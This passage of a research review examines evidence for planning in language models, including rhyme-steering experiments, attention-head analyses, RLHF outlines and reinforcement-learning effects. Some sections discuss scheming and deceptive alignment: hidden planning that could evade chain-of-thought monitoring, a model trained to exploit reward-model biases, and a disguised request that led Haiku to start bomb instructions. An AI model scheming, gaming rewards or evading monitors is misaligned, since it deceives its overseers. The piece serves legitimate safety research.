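Jacopin used publicly available cross-layer transcoders to try to reproduce the Haiku steering experiment in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Gemma never rhymed when given a single line, but with an opening couplet it rhymed 78% of the time. Jacopin therefore used four-line verses that lacked only the end of the last line as prompts. In one, the third line ended in "about" and the fourth began "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed the features for the "-out" rhyme and injected a feature for "around" at each position in turn. The probability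 of "around" was 46% when the feature was injected at the last position and about 0.00000005 when it was injected anywhere else.

The first version of the paper presented this as a replication, but a note added in July 2026 describes an important difference. In Haiku, the intervention worked only at the line break, before the model had written any of the line. In the two small models, the same intervention did nothing at the line break and worked only at the final token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme word. So only the Haiku experiment shows a model holding a word in advance.

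The effect was also usually small. Across 136 combinations of prompt and rhyme in Gemma, the median probability of the injected word was about seven in a billion, and it reached 10% or more in only nine. The last position had the largest effect in 70% of the combinations in Gemma and in 36 of 44 in Llama.

#### Heads that might carry the decision

Jacopin also looked for attention heads that carry the decision to the output, since attribution graphs can't show changes in attention. In Gemma, the intervention changed one head in layer 21 the most. Its share of attention to the supposed planning site fell from 32% to 27%, while the share for a head in layer 20 rose from 11% to 13%. Jacopin interprets this as the first head carrying less information about the original rhyme and the second carrying more about the new one.

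These figures come from a single prompt, although the layer-21 head also changed most with a larger transcoder. In Llama, the leading head differed from prompt to prompt. A change in attention also doesn't show that a head matters to the output. Showing that would require disabling the head or replacing what it copies. If the effective site is the last position, the decision is already where the model uses it, so no head has to move it there.

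#### The test of irrevocability

Jacopin tested whether later layers could overturn a commitment by making Gemma favour "around" and then injecting "back" in layers 23 to 25, at up to twice the strength. The probability of "back" rose only to 0.0014%, while "around" rose from 46% to 51%. The layer-21 head didn't change, which Jacopin takes as further evidence that the commitment was fixed.

The unchanged head isn't evidence of this, because nothing done in layers 23 to 25 can affect layer 21 in the same forward pass. The failure of "back" is more informative, but "back" might be too weak a feature to change the output from such late layers even with no competing word. Injecting it there without first injecting "around" would have tested this. The experiment also shows only that one artificial change didn't cancel another, not whether the network can detect its own mistakes.

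Jacopin reports the same pattern for facts. In Llama, he replaced the hidden states at a sentence's subject with those from a sentence about a different subject. This changed 22.5% of predictions in the first four layers and none of 596 in the last four. He concludes that the model's answer was fixed by layer 12. But later positions may have copied the information by then, as they do with rhymes in Gemma-3-27B.

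Jacopin acknowledges another explanation, that transformers rarely reverse a strong prediction in their last layers because each layer adds to the hidden state rather than replacing it. The earlier claim that commitment requires more than 16 layers rested on a comparison of two models with different training, and the revised paper treats it as only a hypothesis.

This single-author study covers two small models, and its most ambitious claims are based on very few prompts. Its best contribution is the negative finding about the line break, which anyone with the same open models and a consumer graphics card can check. Its claim that ordinary steering can't reveal planning is harder to accept. Six ordinary steering methods failed at the position Jacopin used, but Maar and colleagues steered rhymes in 23 models by changing the last word of the first line.

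Haiku also followed an injected "green" even though the word broke the rhyme. But it can change course after it starts writing. Lindsey and colleagues studied a disguised request that led Haiku to begin instructions for making a bomb. After the words "To make a bomb," features for a harmful request were active, but the model usually continued. Once it had named the first ingredient, it was very likely to keep listing ingredients until the end of the clause or sentence. It had a better opportunity to refuse when it began a new sentence. The correction came over many forward passes, and the grammar of the unfinished sentence delayed it.

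### One mechanism or many

Hanna and Ameisen found what they call "piecemeal planning abilities" in Qwen3. A model may plan for "an accountant" but not for a rhyme, because the choice between "a" and "an" comes up more often in training and is easier to get right. They suggest that backward planning is hard to learn, since the connection from "accountant" to "an" doesn't help a model prepare for a rhyme. Models may learn such connections only after they run out of simpler ways to reduce their loss.

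Maar and colleagues instead call implicit planning a general mechanism, because steering changed both rhymes and answers, along with the words before them, in every model they tested. But they also found separate circuits for the two tasks. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as one mechanism. Both studies found that a representation of something later influences an earlier word, and that different parts of the network are involved in different tasks. A general planner should be able to use the same parts for a new kind of target, and neither study found that.

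Better evidence of a shared mechanism comes from a model that Marks and colleagues gave a hidden goal. They trained it on documents about supposed biases in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases. It began to exploit others that training had never rewarded, such as a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself.

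Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 short dialogues, but in only one when they presented the same text without the dialogue format. Suppressing the bias features lowered the probability that the model would start an extra verse from 48% to 12%. In another example, the model followed a list of law schools with a reminder to call emergency services 42% of the time and a reminder to vote 56% of the time. Suppressing the features lowered these rates to 6% and 0%.

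Like a goal, one representation thus influenced several unrelated behaviors, including some that training hadn't specifically taught. But when the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, which it had been trained to do, most of the influence came from direct associations with recipes. The graphs also don't show the model estimating how a reward model would score different answers. The features were active in every dialogue and triggered particular behaviors when the context suited them, which could work without search.

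### Outlines that recur across answers

Most of the evidence for planned words concerns a single line or sentence. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) looked for longer plans in models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to prefer. They sampled 100 answers to each of 80 short prompts. On average, the most common run of ten words or word parts appeared in 60% of an RLHF model's answers. Long phrases often recurred word for word, in the same order, with varied text in between. Base models showed no such structure, even when the researchers adjusted the sampling so that both kinds of model were similarly varied overall.

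Li and colleagues call these recurring phrases an implicit blueprint. They argue that a model that acts over a long text has to make its own future behavior predictable. A fixed outline could do this without the model representing the last section when it starts the first. Each phrase could make the next one likely, much as someone who knows a song can continue from any line without thinking about the ending. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to find a representation of a later phrase in an early hidden state and show that changing this representation alters the text leading up to that phrase.

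### Constant time per token

Kambhampati and colleagues make a more general objection to the idea that language models plan. They argue that a model can't be doing principled reasoning on its own, because it takes the same time to produce each token. Their example is the question of whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic. A computer can eventually confirm any theorem that does follow, but no procedure can always identify those that don't. No fixed amount of time is therefore enough for every case, yet a model asked for an immediate answer gives one after a single pass. They add that asking for written reasoning changes the original problem.

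The time per token grows with the length of the text, because attention has more to process, but the number of layers is fixed, so one pass can't solve every planning problem. A network could still score four possible endings for a line and choose the best in a fixed number of steps, and a network that did this would meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer. People also have a limited capacity for planning, as Maar and colleagues note, but still plan ahead when they speak.

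Hubinger and colleagues expect learned search to be less likely when computation is limited, because rules prepared in training take less time to run than a search does. They expect it to be more likely when a model can save and recall intermediate results. Both conditions partly apply to transformers, because their fixed depth limits computation but they can store results for later positions.

Kambhampati and colleagues also cite tests of whole written plans. In the block-stacking puzzle Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved about 35% of problems and Claude 3 Opus 59% without a worked example in the prompt. Neither solved even 1% when the actions and objects had misleading names, although renaming them makes no difference to a conventional planning program. They concluded that the models were mostly retrieving approximate plans. This was good evidence about models from early 2024, but it may not hold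 for current ones, given how well GPT-6 Astra does on chess puzzles without written reasoning.

### Hidden planning and scheming

The dispute matters for AI safety because of scheming, in which a model works towards secret goals. Hanna and Ameisen note that earlier researchers got models to scheme and caught it by reading the models' chains of thought. A model that could do the necessary planning in its hidden states might avoid this kind of monitoring.

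Hubinger and colleagues describe a particularly serious version, deceptive alignment, in which a learned optimizer has an objective other than the intended one but understands enough about its training to temporarily behave as its developers want. Such a model would need an objective that persists across situations, some knowledge of how training works, and a way to choose behavior for its later effects, none of which is required to prepare to write "accountant".

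Hanna and Ameisen saw little complex planning in Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, but they recommend monitoring the ability because it grew with model size. Current tools offer limited reassurance about larger models. Lindsey and colleagues say their method could easily miss the relevant computation, so finding nothing wrong would be only very modest evidence that a model was safe.

### Training on a model's own outputs

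During initial training, a model never has to continue from its own mistakes. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs could create more pressure to plan, because the model then has to continue from its own choices.

The basic form of such training shows why. The model writes a whole answer $y$ and receives a reward $R$, and training follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\left[ R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \right]$$

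Here $p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gave to token $t$ given the tokens before it. The reward for the complete answer multiplies the term for every token, including the first. An early word that tends to lead to a bad ending therefore becomes less likely, even if it was a sensible continuation. A model could avoid such words by representing the ending in advance, but it could also learn to avoid them without doing so.

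In an early test, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on a late layer of Llama 2 7B to predict up to three tokens beyond the next one. The probes did better on the RLHF version than on the base version when they used each model's hidden states to predict that model's own text. However, the RLHF version also writes more predictable text. The base model's hidden states were better at predicting the RLHF model's words than the other way round, which is hard to explain if RLHF had mainly added planning. Maar and colleagues cite this work when they suggest that later training may boost planning, but their own comparison of base and instruction-tuned models doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

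A more direct test gives the idea little support. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) followed models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters as they learned tic-tac-toe through reinforcement learning. Training changed which features dominated the middle of the network but neither added nor removed information about the game's concepts. The models improved by relying more on cues in the prompt, not by forming new higher-level abstractions.

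Tic-tac-toe is an unfavourable place to look for new planning, though. Hubinger and colleagues use it as their example of a game that can be played perfectly by following simple rules, so training need not produce a search. The experiment also covered hidden states only at the end of the prompt and in 11 of 28 layers. The paper proposes Connect Four and route planning on a grid as next steps, where looking ahead would be more useful.
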